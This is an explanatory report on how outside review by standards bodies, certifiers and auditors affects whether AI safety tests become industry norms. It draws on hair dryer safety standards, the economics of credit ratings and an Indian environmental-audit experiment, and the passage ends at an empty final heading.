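# How external review shapes whether AI safety standards become industry norms

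## How a company's safety test becomes an industry norm

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) write most of the first safety tests for their own systems. A company chooses which dangers to test for, builds the test and sets the score at which it considers a model safe enough to release. Many of these tests are used only inside the company, but competitors adopt others, which then enter written standards, contracts and laws until the industry accepts a passing score as sufficient. External review is any examination of a safety claim or standard by people outside the company, whether they work for a standards body, a certifier, an audit firm or an organisation that tests AI models. Whether these reviewers can stop a weak test from becoming the norm depends on when they get involved and what they have a mandate to examine.

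### Who does what: the case of the hair dryer

Most of the vocabulary comes from older industries and is easiest to explain with a household appliance. *Substantial Product Hazard List* (2011), a rule from the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), explains that the heating element in a hand-held hair dryer is in effect a bare live wire, so a dryer that falls into a bathtub can electrocute the person using it. Underwriters Laboratories (UL), a private American safety organisation, publishes UL 859, which sets out the protections a household dryer must have. UL 859 is a standard, meaning a written set of requirements that a recognised body adopts for repeated use.

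OSHA's *Certification of Workplace Products by Nationally Recognized Testing Laboratories* (2010), a bulletin from the US workplace safety regulator, describes how a laboratory certifies, or states in writing, that a product used at work meets a safety standard. Such products would include a hair salon's dryers. The laboratory tests a sample against the standard, inspects the factory, lets the manufacturer put the laboratory's mark on each unit, and returns periodically to confirm that the factory still makes the same product.

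An audit examines products, records or practices against stated criteria. In a third-party audit, the auditor is independent of the company. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for this work, bases independence on who controls the auditor, so it treats an audit by a consultant working on the company's behalf and under its direction as the company checking itself.

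OSHA writes none of the dryer's technical requirements. It examines laboratories and recognises those it finds independent and technically capable. Formal recognition that a certifier or auditor is competent and impartial is generally called accreditation. OSHA's *Frequently Asked Questions* adds that recognising a laboratory does not mean endorsing the equipment it certifies. So the factory answers to the laboratory, which answers to the regulator, and ordinarily none of them reconsiders UL 859.

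In AI, a safety benchmark often plays the role of UL 859's requirements. It is a defined test or threshold for judging whether a system or company is safe enough. *Between Rigor and Reality* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual form as a curated dataset plus a metric for scoring how a model behaves in risky situations. A baseline is the level that companies, buyers or regulators treat as sufficient. An industry norm is a practice that most companies follow and that others expect of them, whether or not a law requires it. Baselines and norms can both exist without a written standard.

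### Five steps from test to norm

A safety test usually starts on the path to becoming an industry norm when one company adopts it. Developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems of the day) often set the test's thresholds in a frontier safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what safeguards each level requires. Outsiders have the least information at this stage. Li and colleagues, drawing on earlier interviews with benchmark users, report that companies rarely share their internal tests or open them to outside scrutiny. Their own interviews with benchmark developers are consistent with this, though they spoke to only five. Those in industry relied on deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour, user logs and user feedback, and did not use published benchmarks. An evaluator invited by the company can object to its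 test in a report, while other researchers can publish a counter-test, a different test of the same property on which the model does worse, if the model is available to them.

Next, rivals copy the test, without needing any agreement to do so. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, note that some companies define acceptable risk relative to what competitors have already deployed, so one company's release can loosen another's threshold. Research benchmarks spread by habit in much the same way. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) gives the example of RealToxicityPrompts, a test for hateful and toxic output that depends on an automated scoring service now close to shutdown. It became the accepted standard for classifying toxicity, and evaluators built it into larger test suites despite its known biases. At this stage, critics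 can publish objections and customers can ask for a different test, but nobody is required to respond.

Third, an industry group or a standards body writes the practice down. Objectors can now comment on a draft, and those with a seat on the committee can vote against it, but they are opposing a practice that already exists. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes early norms about access, evaluation and disclosure as a kind of "soft law" that shapes what formal oversight can later demand.

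Fourth, buyers, insurers or laws refer to the test. For AI, most such references have so far been general. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) notes that the EU's AI Act, the risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and China's rules on generative AI do not require a specific benchmark, but that scores matter far more once somebody uses them for compliance or purchasing. The rules for hair dryers are more specific. Under a 2008 statute, CPSC may list a missing feature as a hazard only if a voluntary standard already covers it, the standard has worked, and most products already comply. CPSC estimated compliance above 95 percent, and in 2011 it wrote UL 859's immersion protection, already an industry norm, into federal rules.

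Outsiders have their strongest formal tools at this fourth step. Anyone can comment on a proposed rule (CPSC received six comments on the dryers, all broadly in favour). An insurer can refuse cover, and an injured customer can go to court. A certifier can refuse its mark, but that normally means the product failed the standard. A certifier who thinks the standard itself is too weak can do little except decline the work. In Europe, a member state can formally object to a harmonised standard, which is written at the European Commission's request and lets companies that follow it be presumed to comply with the law.

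Finally, the test becomes hard to change because factories, contracts and comparisons with past scores all depend on it. The 2011 rule cites UL 859 by edition and revision date, so a stricter edition has no legal force until CPSC amends its rule. With AI benchmarks, the problem is instead that nobody is in charge of retiring them. Li and colleagues find no established norms for when to retire or revise a benchmark, and no equivalent of the notices software developers use to warn users against an outdated library. One of their interviewees did not know whether anyone was using the benchmark.

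In *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards*, Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2024) go further and call fixed audit standards for AI harmful. They argue that a standard suited to ChatGPT at its release would have been insufficient by the end of 2023, because the underlying model and what users could do with it had changed. They propose a permanent board that keeps revising the standards. This would give a reviewer the standing to object at the stage when objections are most disruptive. But companies would have to meet changing requirements, and scores from different years would be hard to compare. The board could also fall under the industry's influence, a risk that Manheim and colleagues themselves raise, citing the history of pharmaceutical regulation.

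### Conformity checks and adequacy reviews

A conformity check establishes whether a company meets a given standard, but not whether the standard is strict enough or measures the right thing. An adequacy review addresses that second question. Homewood and colleagues make this distinction for safety frameworks, where a compliance review establishes whether a company follows its framework and an adequacy review establishes whether the framework, and the way the company applies it, is good enough for the risks.

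Under the international definitions, an audit is almost necessarily a check of conformity to existing requirements. In the ISO/IEC vocabulary, somebody must define the requirements before the audit begins, so an auditor can report that a requirement is too weak only if the engagement allows it. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a NIST primer, uses a coffee pot to illustrate the danger. A standard that covers the cord but not the heating element cannot assure a buyer that the pot is electrically safe, however carefully the laboratory tests the cord.

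From October 1987, the UL 859 standard required hair dryers to protect against immersion, but only with the switch in the "off" position. A laboratory could correctly pass a dryer that might still kill someone if it fell into the bath while running. CPSC counted 39 electrocutions from hair dryers in water between 1987 and 1990.

A hypothetical AI company promises that its model will block at least 90 percent of dangerous requests, measured on 1,000 requests that its own staff wrote. An independent auditor runs the test properly, counts 920 blocked requests and reports 92 percent. Sampling error is about 1.7 percentage points either way, so the model meets the target even at the low end of that range. But nobody has checked whether 90 percent is enough, or whether those 1,000 requests are the right ones to test.

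A block rate per request, such as the 90 percent figure, is a poor measure of how often a determined person fails, because that person can try more than once. The model let through 80 requests, or 8 percent. If each attempt had an independent 8 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be 1 − 0.92¹⁰, or about 57 percent. This is only an illustration, because real attempts are not independent (people learn from a refusal, and a model may refuse the same request every time). The content of the requests also matters, since letting through 8 percent of requests for instructions for making a pathogen is more serious than letting through 8 percent of requests for insults.

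An auditor's score can be accurate for the test set but overstate how many dangerous requests a model blocks in real use. Suppose the test set has 1,000 dangerous requests. The model blocks 891 of the 900 blunt ones, or 99 percent, but only 29 of the 100 disguised as fiction or homework. The auditor correctly reports that the model blocked 92 percent of the test set. If half of the dangerous requests in real use are disguised, the model blocks only 64 percent of dangerous requests there.

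The term "blocked" also needs scrutiny, because a model that refused every request would score 100 percent on the invented company's test. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (2026), a catalogue of AI safety benchmarks, shows that some measures of refusal and compliance reward refusing harmful requests, while others reward answering safe ones, abstaining when uncertain, or following professional ethics.

A rival then announces a score of 95 percent on its own, easier test set. A bank comparing suppliers writes "independently audited, at least 90 percent" into its contracts because it needs a figure and this one is available. Ninety percent has now become the baseline without any of the audit reports behind it being false.

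Conformity checks are still useful, because without them outsiders cannot tell whether a company keeps its own promises. Homewood and colleagues note that employees may also tell a reviewer about problems they have not reported to senior management, though they list a false sense of security among the risks. Adequacy reviews are much easier to dispute. One developer whom Li and colleagues interviewed, who built a mental health benchmark, found that even clinical psychiatrists struggled to agree on what counts as harm. A company can reply to a critical adequacy review, sometimes fairly, that the reviewer has merely replaced one judgement with another.

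Brundage and colleagues want auditors to verify company claims, evaluate practices against relevant standards, and define their own metrics where the company's fall short. They concede that this requires meaningful standards to audit against, which leaves auditors dependent on whoever writes those standards.

### What would count as influence

External review changes a norm when an outsider's finding leads a company, a standards body or a legislature to raise a threshold, withdraw a test, delay a release or rewrite a rule. Showing that this happened requires evidence of the finding, the change and a connection between them, because a change that follows a critical report may have had other causes.

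According to the Consumer Product Safety Commission's (CPSC) own account, its staff studied how small children behave and estimated that protecting hair dryers against electrocution in water only when switched off would leave about eight deaths a year among children under ten. They recommended that UL require protection in both the "on" and "off" positions. CPSC's research had also shown that a miniature circuit interrupter could be built into a hair dryer, which made it hard to argue that full protection was impractical. Before the change took effect, CPSC's *Some New Hair Dryers Offer Improved Electrocution Protection When Immersed In Water* identified models that already met the coming requirement, partly to encourage other manufacturers to follow.

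The new requirement took effect on January 1, 1991:

| Period | Immersion protection that UL 859 required | Reported electrocutions | Yearly average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1980–1986 | None | 110 | 15.7 |
| 1987–1990 | Switch "off" only (from October 1987) | 39 | 9.75 |
| 1991–1997 | Switch "off" or "on" | 12 | 1.71 |
| 1998–2007 | Switch "off" or "on" | 3 | 0.3 |

CPSC is praising its own work here, and in its 2011 rule it gives part of the credit to the 1990 edition of the National Electrical Code, which had introduced the same protection and which UL followed. The figures also lag behind the standard because old dryers stayed in use for years. But whether CPSC or the Code prompted the change, the pressure that moved the threshold came from outside the manufacturers.

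Much of what passes for influence in AI is weaker than a change in a company's safety threshold. Brundage and colleagues report that government testers in Britain and the United States found safety problems before release and that the developers addressed them. These fixes to a product are useful, but the company's threshold may not have changed. A delayed release is better evidence of influence, because the outsider's finding changed what the company would otherwise have done. An invitation to review, or a favourable audit, does not show influence by itself.

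This way of counting will miss cases where a company tightens its safeguards in anticipation of a review, because no outsider's finding will appear in the record.

The available evidence varies widely in what it can establish. Economic theory can show the direction in which payment and competition influence a reviewer, but not the size of the effect. Experiments on auditors can measure the size, because researchers can change who pays while keeping everything else the same, though the auditors they have studied work in other fields. Case histories from other industries follow a standard over decades, and disasters are overrepresented in them because disasters leave inquiries and archives behind. Committee records show who was a member when an AI standard was written, but much less about whose argument won. Studies of benchmarks bear directly on whether a standard is adequate, since a threshold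 means little if the score does not track safety. Laws and accords show what reviewers are entitled to, which may be more than they get. The experience of outside evaluators at AI companies is the most directly relevant evidence, but there is the least of it, in part because, as Brundage and colleagues observe, developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that uses non-public information.

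## What economic theory predicts when the reviewed company pays

In most markets for certification, the company under review chooses the reviewer and pays the fee. Economists have modelled this arrangement for decades, mostly to study bond ratings and technical standards. Their models differ on whether having more reviewers makes the published results better or worse, and much of the difference comes from different assumptions about buyers.

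### Why an honest certifier may reveal only pass or fail

An honest certifier can still tell buyers very little. Lizzeri (1999), in *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries*, shows that, under certain conditions, a monopoly certifier earns the most by revealing only whether a product meets a minimal standard. Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2010), in *The Credit Ratings Game*, point out that the certifier in this kind of model commits to a disclosure rule in advance. It withholds information because that is more profitable, without lying or taking bribes.

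A simplified version with numbers shows why. Suppose products are worth anything from $0 to $100 to buyers, with every value equally likely. Only sellers know what their own products are worth, but the certifier can find out at no cost. When buyers can't tell products apart, they pay the average value of those products.

If the certifier publishes exact values for a fee P, only sellers whose products are worth more than some cut-off c will pay. Uncertified products then sell for their average value, c/2. A seller at the cut-off is indifferent between paying and not paying, so c − P = c/2, which gives P = c/2. The certifier's income per seller is (c/2)(1 − c/100), which is highest when c is 50. It therefore charges $25, half the sellers pay, and it earns an average of $12.50 per seller.

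Now suppose the certifier gives every product the same certificate. Certified products sell for $50, the overall average. If buyers assume that anything without a certificate is worthless, every seller will pay up to $50 to get one, and the certifier earns four times as much by revealing nothing. If some products were worth less than nothing because they injured people, the certifier would apply the minimal standard in Lizzeri's result, excluding only those products because including them would lower the price of a certificate.

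Sellers of the best products lose most when a certifier publishes little, so a rival could win their business by offering to publish more. Lizzeri finds that competition between certifiers can therefore lead to full disclosure.

*Coarse Grades*, a paper on how certifiers report quality, notes that real certifiers such as Underwriters Laboratories typically treat exact test results as confidential.

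The paper uses "coarse grades" to mean labels such as pass or fail. It contrasts two labels on American household products. The voluntary Energy Star label shows only that a product met a standard for low energy use, while the mandatory EnergyGuide label gives the product's exact energy use and expected cost.

A pass mark still raises quality somewhat. *Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality* (Albano and Lizzeri, 2001) models sellers who choose how good to make their products. They choose higher quality when there is a certifier, though not as high as if buyers could see everything. In AI, a single dominant certifier would have a commercial reason to sell a "meets the standard" mark rather than publish scores. A company that went well beyond the threshold would then get no more credit than one that barely cleared it.

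### Friendly standards bodies and slow committees

A company that wants its own test to become a standard may also be able to choose among standards bodies. Lerner and Tirole (2006), in *A Model of Forum Shopping*, study sponsors who try to persuade users by choosing among certifiers that vary in independence. Users know how sympathetic each certifier is to sponsors, so an endorsement from one that would approve anything doesn't persuade them. The sponsor therefore looks for the friendliest certifier that users will still believe.

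In a simplified version of the model, a proposal is worth a + b to users, who already know a, and the certifier discovers b. A neutral certifier endorses the proposal if a + b is at least zero, while one with a bias of B towards the sponsor endorses it if a + b + B is at least zero. If b is equally likely to fall anywhere between −10 and 10, users will accept an endorsement only when B is at most 10 + a.

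A sponsor with a poor reputation (a = −6) has a 20 percent chance of endorsement from a neutral certifier and a 40 percent chance from the most lenient certifier that users will believe. For a sponsor with a better reputation (a = −2), the chances are 40 and 80 percent. The better a sponsor's reputation, the more lenient its certifier can be before users stop believing the endorsement. With the most lenient certifier they will believe, users only break even on average, so the sponsor captures the whole benefit of the review.

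Chiao, Lerner and Tirole, in *The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations*, studied the rules of real standards bodies and found correlations that fit this model. Bodies friendlier to sponsors demanded fewer concessions from them, though this link was weaker where sponsors had few bodies to choose from. Better standards also tended to go to friendlier bodies.

Once a standards body takes up the work, its members still have to agree. Farrell and Simcoe (2009), in *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization*, model this as a war of attrition, in which each side holds out until one gives up. Each of two companies has a proposal whose quality, q, only that company knows. If the committee adopts a proposal of quality q, its sponsor gets Wq and the other company gets Lq, with W larger than L. Vested interest is the gap between W and L as a fraction of L, v = (W − L)/L. Both companies earn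 nothing until they agree, and they discount future payoffs at a rate r.

A company with a better proposal gains more from winning, so it waits longer, and the better proposal wins. A company with a proposal of quality q concedes at time

t(q) = (v/r) × [ln μ − ln K(q)]

where μ is the average quality of proposals and K(q) is the part of that average that comes from proposals better than q. If qualities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, this simplifies to t(q) = −(v/r) ln(1 − q²). Suppose the winner gets half as much again as the loser (v = 0.5) and the discount rate is 10 percent a year. If the weaker proposal has a quality of 0.5, the committee takes about 1.4 years. If it has a quality of 0.8, the committee takes about 5.1 years, even though both proposals are then good and the choice between them matters less.

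Farrell and Simcoe find that a neutral member who doesn't know which proposal is better can still help by letting the argument run for a while and then picking at random. In this example, the best time to step in is after about 1.4 years, when the weaker proposals have dropped out. Reducing vested interest also shortens the wait without harming the selection. Real delays can be long. The International Electrotechnical Commission reported an average development time of 87 months in 1991, though by 1999 it said it finished a fifth of its standards in under three years.

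The model probably overstates how well committees write safety standards. In the model, nobody earns anything until the members agree, but an AI company whose own test already serves as the baseline can keep selling its product during the negotiations. It loses little by waiting, so it can outlast a rival with a better proposal. The model also measures success by what the participants get. If both companies prefer a lax threshold, the committee will choose the better of two lax proposals.

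### Shopping among auditors

Shopping among reviewers can distort results even if every reviewer is competent and unbiased. Skreta and Veldkamp (2009) assume that each rating agency honestly estimates an asset's value and that the issuer can choose which ratings to publish. If each estimate equals the true value plus a random error averaging zero, the highest of several estimates will on average be too high. With normally distributed errors of standard deviation σ, the higher of two exceeds the true value by about 0.56σ on average, and the highest of three by about 0.85σ. The bias is therefore small for simple assets, on which the agencies nearly agree, and large for complex ones, provided that some buyers take the published rating at face value.

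The same thing happens when the result is pass or fail. If each auditor independently passes a weak system with probability p, the chance that at least one of k auditors passes it is 1 − (1 − p)^k. The table uses p = 0.2. In the last two columns, the auditors' results are not independent. Half of all weak systems are assumed to have a flaw that each auditor misses 40 percent of the time, and the other half to have flaws that every auditor catches, so a single auditor still passes 20 percent of weak systems.

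| Auditors approached | At least one passes it (independent) | All pass it (independent) | At least one passes it (shared blind spot) | All pass it (shared blind spot) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 49% | 0.8% | 39% | 3.2% |
| 5 | 67% | 0.03% | 46% | 0.5% |

If each of five independent auditors has a 20 percent chance of passing a weak system, a company that is allowed to hide failed audits has a 67 percent chance of getting at least one pass. If it has to publish all five results, its chance of showing no failures is about one in 3,000. The harm from shopping for auditors therefore depends heavily on whether outsiders can see the failed audits.

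The assumption that auditors err independently is probably too strong for AI, because they may rely on the same public benchmarks and on information from the same company. If their errors overlap, a company gains less from shopping for a lenient auditor, but unanimous approval is also weaker evidence that a system is safe. If all five auditors ran an identical test, they would pass the same 20 percent of weak systems, and the last four audits would add nothing. The value of p may also rise above 0.2, because an auditor who knows that the client is talking to competitors has a reason to be lenient. If p rises to 0.4, a company with a weak system has a 78 percent chance of getting a pass from at least one of three independent auditors.

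### When honesty pays

Bolton and colleagues add the possibility that the reviewer lies. In their model, an investment is equally likely to be good or bad. A good one never defaults, and a bad one defaults with probability d. A rating agency posts a fee, f, and then receives a signal about the investment that is correct with probability e. It proposes a rating, and the issuer pays only if it wants that rating published. If the agency calls an investment good and it defaults, the agency loses reputation worth R.

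When the signal is bad, the investment is bad with probability e, so it defaults with probability ed. An issuer has no reason to pay for a bad rating, so an honest agency earns nothing. An agency that reports "good" anyway collects the fee f but loses R if the investment defaults, so its expected profit is f − edR. Honesty is more profitable only if edR is greater than f.

Better methods (a higher e) do not necessarily stop agencies from inflating ratings. They make a false rating more likely to end in an embarrassing default, but they also make the agency's approval more valuable, so it can charge a higher fee. In the model, agencies inflate ratings more in boom times, when defaults are rarer and more investors trust ratings, and more for large or repeat clients.

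Bolton and colleagues also find that two agencies often serve the market worse than one because the issuer buys only the flattering ratings, even though two ratings could give investors more information. Lizzeri's result on competition appears to be the opposite because his buyers are suspicious of a missing certificate, whereas some investors in the ratings model take what they see at face value. Which model fits AI better depends on whether customers know, and care, which reviews a company chose not to publish.

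By the same reasoning, an auditor who cares only about money will report honestly if the penalty for a false report, multiplied by the probability of detection, exceeds the value of the business at stake. If a false favourable report would secure $5 million of business and has a 5 percent chance of being detected, the penalty must exceed $100 million. If the penalty comes ten years later and the auditor discounts the future at 10 percent a year, it must exceed about $259 million.

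Actual fines can be far smaller. Scholl's *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* cites a $745,000 fine faced by accountants for the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX. At a 5 percent chance of detection, a fine of that size would deter a purely self-interested auditor only if the auditor stood to gain less than about $37,000 from misconduct.

The threat of losing other clients can replace much of the fine. If exposure would also cost the auditor $60 million in business from other clients, the fine in the first example need only exceed $40 million. Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron, lost its customers after Enron's collapse. But Scholl notes that governments have since avoided destroying large accounting firms, because so few are left. Raising a fine above the value of the firm's assets adds no deterrence, since the firm can't pay the excess.

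Reputation keeps a reviewer accurate only if somebody notices its mistakes. Piccolo and Shapiro (2022), in *Credit Ratings and Market Information*, show that trading in credit risk can discipline rating agencies because the market price makes their errors easier to see. The nearest equivalent for AI would be an insurance premium, if insurers priced the risks of individual models. A reviewer can also exploit a good reputation. Bolton and colleagues describe an earlier model by Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet in which an agency builds trust through accurate ratings and later sells inflated ones.

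The money-only rule probably exaggerates how often auditors lie. Many take professional pride in their work, and the person who signs a report may risk a career for a small part of the firm's fee. The rule also doesn't account for unconscious bias. A fee can sway an auditor's judgement without any decision to cheat, and fines do little about a bias the auditor hasn't noticed.

### Credit rating agencies before 2008

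Before the financial crisis, banks bundled mortgages and other loans into securities and sold them in slices, the safest of which were repaid first. Many investors relied on ratings from Standard & Poor's, Moody's and Fitch, whose best grade was AAA. The bank selling the securities paid the agency, typically only if the agency issued the rating. Brian Clarkson, then president of Moody's Investors Service, acknowledged in 2008 that "there is a lot of rating shopping that goes on". Moody's profits tripled between 2002 and 2006. From 2007 the agencies downgraded many of these securities.

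Several studies that Bolton and colleagues review fit the models. Griffin and Tang found that agencies often adjusted the results of their own risk models, usually upwards. Ashcraft and colleagues found that ratings of mortgage-backed securities were least accurate at the peak of the housing boom. Becker and Milbourn found that ratings of ordinary corporate bonds got worse as competition from Fitch increased. He, Qian and Strahan found that agencies gave more favourable ratings to securities from large issuers, which were hard to replace as clients. In one sample of securities backed by subprime mortgages, twelve banks accounted for 80 percent of the business. Auditors of frontier AI would depend on similarly few clients.

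But the banks' payments alone don't easily explain the timing of inflated ratings. Skreta and Veldkamp point out that issuers had been paying for ratings since the 1970s, yet upgrades outnumbered downgrades until shortly before the crisis. If payment alone had inflated ratings, downgrades should have been accumulating for decades. Their explanation is that assets became more complex, which made honest estimates differ more and gave issuers a reason to shop for ratings.

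The agencies also made genuine mistakes. Deven Sharma, the president of Standard & Poor's, told Congress in 2008 that the company's data and assumptions had led it to significantly underestimate the severity of what happened. He had an obvious interest in calling it an error, but an agency with bad incentives can also have a bad model.

The agencies' high profits are also hard to reconcile with the theory. Moody's had operating margins above 50 percent for six years, so the risk of losing future business should have made it careful to protect its reputation. Government recognition is one likely reason it did not. From 1975 the US Securities and Exchange Commission designated certain agencies as nationally recognised, and other regulators relied on the designation. Investors who needed a recognised rating therefore had few alternatives, even if they distrusted the agencies.

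Rules that require a good rating can increase the pressure on raters to give one. *Credit Ratings and Structured Finance* (Josephson and Shapiro, 2015) models a market in which some investors may buy only securities above a minimum quality. In the model, raising that minimum increases rating inflation. A law or purchasing rule that requires a certain AI safety grade could have the same effect if companies choose who grades them.

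Bolton and colleagues used their model to test possible reforms. Under an agreement between New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, and the three agencies, issuers would pay upfront, regardless of the rating. This removes the agency's reason to inflate ratings, but the issuer can still keep a bad rating unpublished, so Bolton and colleagues would also require every rating to be published. Issuers could still sound out agencies informally beforehand. An agency that is paid regardless of the rating also has less reason to invest in accurate methods, so Bolton and colleagues suggest outside oversight of those methods, which in AI would be called an adequacy review.

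### A market of private AI verifiers

The same dispute has reappeared over regulatory markets, a plan for governing AI that Gillian Hadfield, now at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark of Anthropic proposed in 2023. As Scholl summarises this family of proposals, the government sets safety outcomes and licenses private "independent verification organisations", which compete to check whether AI companies achieve those outcomes. A verifier that fails to secure them can lose its licence.

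Andrew Freedman, who runs the nonprofit Fathom, defends a voluntary version of Hadfield and Clark's proposal. Companies that join would have to be certified by a licensed verifier and would get partial protection from some kinds of liability in return. California's SB 813 included a similar idea. Freedman argues that this would "insulate the facts" from politics. Scholl calls that fanciful and notes that the evidence for vaccine safety has not kept vaccines out of politics. He also says that Fathom's version leaves out an important part of the original, the private regulator's power to impose real penalties. Without that power, a verifier can punish a company mainly by dropping it as a paying client.

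Scholl's central objection is that verifiers would check the legal minimum and compete on speed and cost. Farhi, Lerner and Tirole consider a similar possibility in a general model of certification, where certifiers may trade accuracy for speed. Customers might not object, because many of the people an AI system could harm are neither its buyers nor its makers. Someone buying a building, by contrast, wants a strict fire code because they could be inside during a fire. Scholl suggests that some buyers would see a lenient verifier as a sign that the company concentrates on useful features. That would remove the check in Lerner and Tirole's model, where users reject endorsements that serve them badly.

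Scholl relies heavily on the example of the rating agencies, but their history only partly supports him. Issuers paid for ratings for decades before the system failed so badly, so a private review market funded by the companies under review does not necessarily collapse. The deciding factor seems to have been how hard the product was to assess. In this respect, AI looks much more like the complex securities of 2006 than like an ordinary corporate bond, which makes Scholl's conclusion more plausible than his account of the incentives alone does.

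The most direct reply to him is that a verifier caught cheating could lose its licence. Suppose a verifier makes $15 million a year in profit. At a discount rate of 10 percent, its licence is worth $150 million. With a 5 percent chance of detection, cheating costs it $7.5 million on average, which is more than the $5 million of business at stake, so the threat deters cheating. But if competition halves its profits, or if the government revokes only half the licences it should, the expected cost falls to $3.75 million and cheating becomes profitable. If the government instead revokes the licence ten years late, the expected cost is about $2.9 million.

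The proposal has an internal conflict because a licence is most valuable when there are few verifiers, which is also when a government will be most reluctant to revoke one, as governments were with the large accounting firms. Adding verifiers would make each one easier to close, but each would also have less to lose.

Having government set the outcomes also helps, because verifiers can't lower the official target to win clients, but they still decide how to measure it. For common harms, bad measurement will become apparent with later experience. The risk of a rare disaster is much harder to check. To show with 95 percent confidence that a failure happens less than once in 10,000 uses, a verifier needs about 30,000 independent trials with no failures, under conditions that resemble real use. A verifier could approve unsafe systems for years before enough failures occurred to reveal the problem.

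Partial protection from liability could strengthen or weaken a voluntary review scheme. It gives companies a reason to join while leaving them some exposure to lawsuits, but it also makes the certificate more valuable, which increases the reward for finding a lenient verifier. Incentives would improve if a company lost its protection after misleading a verifier, or if the verifier shared liability for negligent approvals.

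The obvious way to stop auditor shopping is to assign verifiers at random. Researchers tried this, along with other changes, with environmental auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. Scholl objects that random assignment would destroy the competition that is supposed to make verifiers innovate, which is true if every licensed verifier gets the same amount of work. But a government could give more assignments to verifiers with better records, so that they compete on accuracy rather than on pleasing clients. Someone would have to recheck a sample of their work to measure its accuracy.

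Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the US board that oversees the auditors of public companies. It could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would have the final say over its standards. They also recommend standard contract terms that prevent companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they review.

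## Experiments and audit records on paid auditors

The best evidence on whether payment distorts an auditor's report comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to change who chose the auditor, who paid and who checked the results. The changes applied to a randomly chosen half of a group of factories, while the other half kept the old system for comparison.

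### How factories in Gujarat bought their audits

From 1996, Gujarat's High Court required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory hired and paid its own audit firm. The firm's staff visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and reported to the regulator. The rules looked strict on paper. Auditors needed relevant degrees and had to renew their certification every two years, no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify a firm that filed inaccurate reports.

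Few of the people involved believed those reports. Auditors and factories told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees ($200 to $300), and factories in the comparison group reported paying about 24,000 on average. A proper audit of a textile plant, by far the most common kind of plant in the study, cost roughly 40,000. At those prices, many auditors can't have taken all the required measurements. The regulator gave the reports only a cursory review, and industry went to court to end the scheme because the regulator wasn't following up on them.

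The trial covered all 473 eligible factories around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. For 2009 and 2010, 233 of them came under the reformed system. The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each of these factories, so it couldn't pick a lenient one or drop a strict one. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit. Staff from engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to remeasure a random fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks, testing for the same pollutants at the same points.

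In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the colleges' measurements earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter earned 40,000 and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000. This kept the average at 45,000. Late that year, the colleges remeasured a sample of factories still under the old system, without warning the auditors or passing the results to the regulator.

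### Readings just below the limit

The legal limit for suspended particles in chimney gas was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the old system, auditors reported that 93 percent of factories met the limit and that 73 percent had readings between 75 and 100 percent of it. The colleges found 19 percent in that range and 59 percent above the limit.

The auditors' readings clustered just below the limit, but the colleges' readings didn't. Clustering alone doesn't prove fraud, because factories might clean up just enough to comply, or the regulator might have set the limit at a level most of them already met. But in either case the colleges' readings would have clustered there too. The colleges also found more very clean chimneys than the auditors had reported. An auditor who wrote down a figure just under the limit saved the cost of measuring, and probably attracted less attention than one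 who reported an unusually low reading.

The table compares the two systems. The figures for all pollutants are approximate because they come from regression estimates.

| Share of readings | Old system | Reformed system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All pollutants, within the limit: auditors | 85% | 67% |
| All pollutants, within the limit: colleges | 56% | 62% |
| Particles, at 75–100% of the limit: auditors | 73% | 39% |
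| Particles, at 75–100% of the limit: colleges | 19% | 14% |

The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent. Out of every 100 readings under the old system, 44 were over the limit, and auditors falsely reported about 29 of those as compliant. Under the reform, 38 were over the limit, and auditors falsely reported about five of those as compliant. Auditors evidently still made up some readings, since they reported far more particle readings just below the limit than the colleges found.

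Nine audit firms in the first year and fifteen in the second worked under both systems at once. Within the same firm, readings from reformed factories were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance than readings taken under the other system. The difference therefore does not simply reflect the reform attracting more honest firms. It is also unlikely that firms became more careful just because they had more money, since they could have spent the extra income on all their audits.

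About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the reformed factories than in the comparison group (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the reduction came from cleaner wastewater, while the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group raise the estimate. Capping the highest 1 percent of readings reduces it to 0.11, although Duflo and colleagues argue that the extreme readings were real, because those factories had a history of violations.

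The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could easily be chance. The improvement came almost entirely from the dirtiest factories, probably because the regulator rarely punished smaller violations. According to its enforcement records, it threatened closure or cut off the electricity in fewer than 10 percent of cases when a factory was less than 50 percent over the limit, but in over 70 percent when a factory exceeded the limit more than tenfold. The limit enforced in practice was therefore well above the written one, and honest audits did not lower it.

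### Why the trial cannot single out one change

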